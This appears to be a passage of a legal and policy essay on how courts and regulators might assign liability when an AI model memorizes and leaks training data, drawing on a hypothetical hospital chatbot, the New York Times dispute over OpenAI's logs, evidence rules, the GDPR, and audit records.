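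A class of authors would ask a broader question, such as what would have happened if the developer had left out a whole collection of books. Nobody had randomized that choice, and training Pythia again would have cost too much. Wei and colleagues instead counted how many similar snippets the data contained for a typical snippet from each collection. They fitted a line relating those counts to the model's loss, then used it to predict the loss if a collection's own snippets disappeared:

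$$\Delta Y_i = \beta\,(\log N_i - \log N_i')$$

$N_i$ is the number of similar snippets before the removal and $N_i'$ is the number after it. If a typical court opinion had 100 similar snippets and 90 were other court opinions, removing the collection of court opinions would leave 10. If only 10 were court opinions, 90 would remain and the prediction would hardly change. Removal mattered most for the collections of court opinions and medical papers, and little for most others.

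This is much weaker evidence than the random comparison. The line is based on 22 points, and the quality of a collection could affect both its loss and its number of similar snippets. The counts were also a poor guide to word-for-word memorization, the kind courts care about most. Wei and colleagues recommend using such predictions to choose which experiments to run. They note that in *Kadrey*, Meta ran additional experiments that left out training data.

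The hospital only fine-tunes, so the full experiment is affordable. An expert could train two new models on the saved notes, one with deduplication and one without, and compare how often each reproduces the patient's note. This works only if the hospital kept an unaltered copy of the notes and the original training settings. Repeating the comparison several times would also help, since training involves chance.

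Wei and colleagues propose putting the burden of proof on the developer in fair use cases. Once an author had shown copying, the developer would have to show that its training decisions did not substantially increase memorization. The author would then have to find gaps in that analysis. A court could also presume the worst about choices the developer refused to disclose. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff still has to prove breach and causation.

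### The dispute over OpenAI's logs

In July 2026 the *New York Times* and other publishers (the News Plaintiffs) asked the New York court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. Their motion starts with what OpenAI had told the court. In September 2024 the company said it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025 its designated witness, Vincent Monaco, declared that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of ChatGPT logs for specific content and that building one would be expensive.

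The publishers say Monaco's testimony in April 2026 contradicted this. They say OpenAI had already built search tools and a filter against copied text in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and by June 2023 held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. They also say OpenAI searched some of its logs for the examples in the *Times*'s complaint soon after the newspaper sued. Much of the quoted testimony is redacted, so outsiders can't check how far it supports the publishers' account.

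In the motion, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the suit began, and of continuing to do so after a May 2025 court order to preserve them. Some were chats that users had deleted or held in a temporary mode. The publishers say OpenAI compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial and systematic copying, to tell the jury so, and to award legal fees. Barring the sample would by itself take away OpenAI's best evidence on copying, its count of 24 verbatim cases.

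OpenAI denies the accusations. In its August response, it said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It described its conduct as routine in heavily litigated cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). A spokesman called the allegations false and an attempt to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). OpenAI had also told the court that the 78 million conversations came from the same body of data as the sample, and in May 2026 it told the publishers that the set had been open to their inspection for over a year.

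In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang criticized OpenAI on a narrower point, finding that Monaco had not been properly prepared for his first deposition and that the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. In the same ruling she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs, which include the 78 million conversations, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She put off an earlier request for sanctions, Bloomberg Law reported. After the July motion she asked both sides to propose a schedule for further briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). In late November, OpenAI's account of the case listed no ruling on the motion.

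Federal Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic records. If a party should have kept a record, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and can't replace it, a court can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The court must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the record before telling jurors to presume it was unfavorable to that party. The duty to preserve records normally begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. For the hospital, that could be the day the patient complains, and it must then stop routinely deleting anything related to her claim.

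Keeping everything creates its own risk, because chat logs are full of secrets. OpenAI (2025) argued that handing over 20 million conversations was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because users had given their conversations to the company voluntarily. That reasoning would do little to reassure a hospital's patients, so the hospital should save records relevant to leaks and delete other conversations on a fixed schedule.

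### Getting an expert past the judge

Both sides will need experts, and under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 the judge must first decide whether an expert's opinion is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Since December 2023 the rule has expressly required the side offering the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it.

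A standard extraction test does well on these questions if the expert also runs it on text the model never saw, because the result gives an error rate. Counting five-word matches without that control gives no error rate. The classifier that Borkar and colleagues published in November 2026 is a less clear case, because its developers tested it widely but few others have. In New York's state courts, where the main question for a new method is whether the relevant field generally accepts it, the classifier would probably not meet that standard yet.

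Judges also expect to know who paid for a study. According to OpenAI, plaintiffs' lawyers cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it, and withdrew it after the court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026.

A court needs evidence about the model in the lawsuit, even when there is good evidence about models in general. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described his general understanding of how AI could harm authors, but wrote that courts "must decide cases based on the evidence presented by the parties". The patient's expert therefore has to test the hospital's own model.

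### Repairs after a leak, and hindsight

If the hospital removes duplicate notes and retrains its model a week after the patient complains, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars her from using the repair to prove that the hospital was negligent. The rule exists so that people don't delay safety improvements for fear of appearing to admit fault. But if the hospital claims that deduplication wasn't feasible, she can show that the hospital did it within a week.

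The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. If the hospital's filter went live in May, a patient harmed in April can't use it to show carelessness, but a patient harmed in June can freely describe the filter and how it failed. Federal appeals courts have also generally admitted tests and investigations done after an accident, so the jury may see the hospital's report on why the note leaked even though the fix is excluded.

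Jurors also have to judge the hospital by what it could have known when it acted, which is hard once they know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. About a quarter of those deciding beforehand thought the precaution necessary. Among others who were told that a flood had happened, more than half thought the city had been negligent for not hiring someone. A dated memo showing what the hospital estimated, and why, gives jurors evidence other than the outcome.

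The same memo can help the patient. If it shows that an engineer warned in February about repeated notes and got no reply, she doesn't need an expert to explain what the field knew.

### Where the data holder must prove its care

European law has a similar test for care but can produce a different result when evidence is missing. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations that handle personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. These factors are close to Hand's, but the article doesn't require multiplying them. The measures it lists include regular testing of whether the protections work.

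In 2019 hackers stole data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. One of those people sued for damages because she feared that someone would misuse her details. In case C-340/21 (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the breach alone did not prove the agency's security measures inadequate, but that the agency had to prove they were adequate. It added that an expert's report is not always necessary or sufficient to prove this, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

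If neither side can show whether the hospital scanned its notes, the patient loses an American negligence case but can win a European one if she proves that the violation harmed her. The Bulgarian case concerned hackers, however, so a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's disclosure of her data in answer to an ordinary question is a security failure or simply unlawful processing.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how they should examine AI models. Regulators should treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A model doesn't pass this test merely because its weights look like numbers. If it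 fails, the GDPR applies to the model itself.

The opinion lists what regulators can look at:

- how the developer chose its sources and cleaned the data;
- training methods that reduce memorization, such as differential privacy;
- measures that limit what the model outputs;
- tests against known attacks, including regurgitation and attempts to learn whether someone's data was in the training set;
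- documents such as risk assessments and the advice of the company's data-protection officer.

A developer that can't document effective measures may breach the GDPR's duty of accountability even if its model has never leaked anything. The opinion leaves regulators to judge each case and doesn't set a number of attacks a model must withstand.

### An audit file

The hospital could meet most of these demands with one file, as long as it starts the file before training.

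| Record | What it helps to prove | When to make it |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources, with a searchable copy or index of the final training text | Whether a passage was in the data, and how often | Before training |
| Settings for deduplication and scanning, with error rates on a labeled sample | Which precautions the hospital took and how well they worked | Before training |
| Notes held back at random, and a sealed list of canaries | How far training caused memorization | Before training |
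| Precautions considered and declined, with estimated costs and risks | What the hospital knew and why it decided as it did | At the time of each decision |
| Extraction tests, with prompts, budgets and thresholds | What a determined user could obtain | Before release and after every change |
| A copy of each released model, with its filter and settings | Whether an expert can reproduce the leak | At release |
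| Filter matches, and the source documents behind answers | Whether text came from training, and how often | Continuously |
| Complaints and the responses to them | When the hospital learned of a leak and how fast it acted | As each arrives |

Once the hospital has trained a model on every note, it can't get a comparison group of held-back notes without training another model. Most of the other early records can still be written late, but they are less convincing. For example, a cost estimate dated the week after a lawsuit looks like an excuse even if it is right.

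A hash function can prove that the file existed by a certain date. The hospital uses it to compute a short code from the file on the day it finishes training and gives only the code to an outside auditor. Years later, anyone can run the same function on the file, and if the codes match, nobody has altered it since. The code reveals nothing about the notes and takes almost no effort to produce, but it can't show that the file was accurate.

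How long to keep the file depends mostly on how long people have to sue. Many states allow two or three years for a negligence claim, often counted from when the injured person discovered the harm, so the hospital should keep the file for several years after it retires the model. The saved model needs the same protection as the notes.

### What an outsider can check

An auditor who has no access to the weights or data can still question the chatbot. Testing for copied novels is easy, because the auditor can buy the books. To test for personal details, the auditor could recruit volunteers who agree to let the auditor ask the chatbot for their phone numbers, with search turned off. Asking for the phone numbers of made-up people would show how often the chatbot invents numbers. The auditor can also test a filter with altered passages to see what gets through, and repeat all the tests whenever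 the developer updates its product.

If 3,000 test prompts produce no leak, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that similar prompts cause leaks less than about 0.1% of the time. A filter may also be hiding text that the model has memorized.

The auditor also cannot see whether the developer removed duplicates, how often its scanner fails, or which canaries it planted. The auditor has to rely on the developer's documents for this information or get partial access, such as software that lets the developer run the auditor's tests and return only the scores. An open-weight model is easier to examine because the auditor can calculate the probability of any passage directly, but its training data may still be secret.

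### When records discourage testing

A complete file also helps the patient's lawyer. If the hospital's tests found ten risky notes and staff removed nine, the lawyer can find the tenth in the file, so managers may conclude that it is safer not to test.

Involving lawyers gives limited protection. *Attorney-client privilege* keeps confidential legal advice out of discovery, but not the underlying facts, and a hospital can't make an ordinary test secret by copying in its lawyer. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the report, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar one even without a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that Judge Stein said in January 2026 that OpenAI's messages with lawyers about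 deleting pirated data might be privileged, but that "it's not a good look" for the company to have wavered in its position.

Project Giraffe shows why a company might decide never to build tools for finding and blocking copied text. If the publishers are right, OpenAI built useful ones, and they are now the main evidence against it. But the publishers' complaint is that OpenAI denied being able to search, so they would have much less to complain about if a company had tested and said so openly.

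Courts could also make it riskier for developers not to check for leaks. An American judge can already tell jurors that reasonable care included testing, and under the European rule a data holder with no records is likely to lose. A legislature could go further and make a developer's own tests inadmissible on the question of negligence if the developer acted on the results within a set time, much as Rule 407 does for repairs made after an injury. The patient would lose some evidence, but she would still have the leak, the training records and her own expert's tests.
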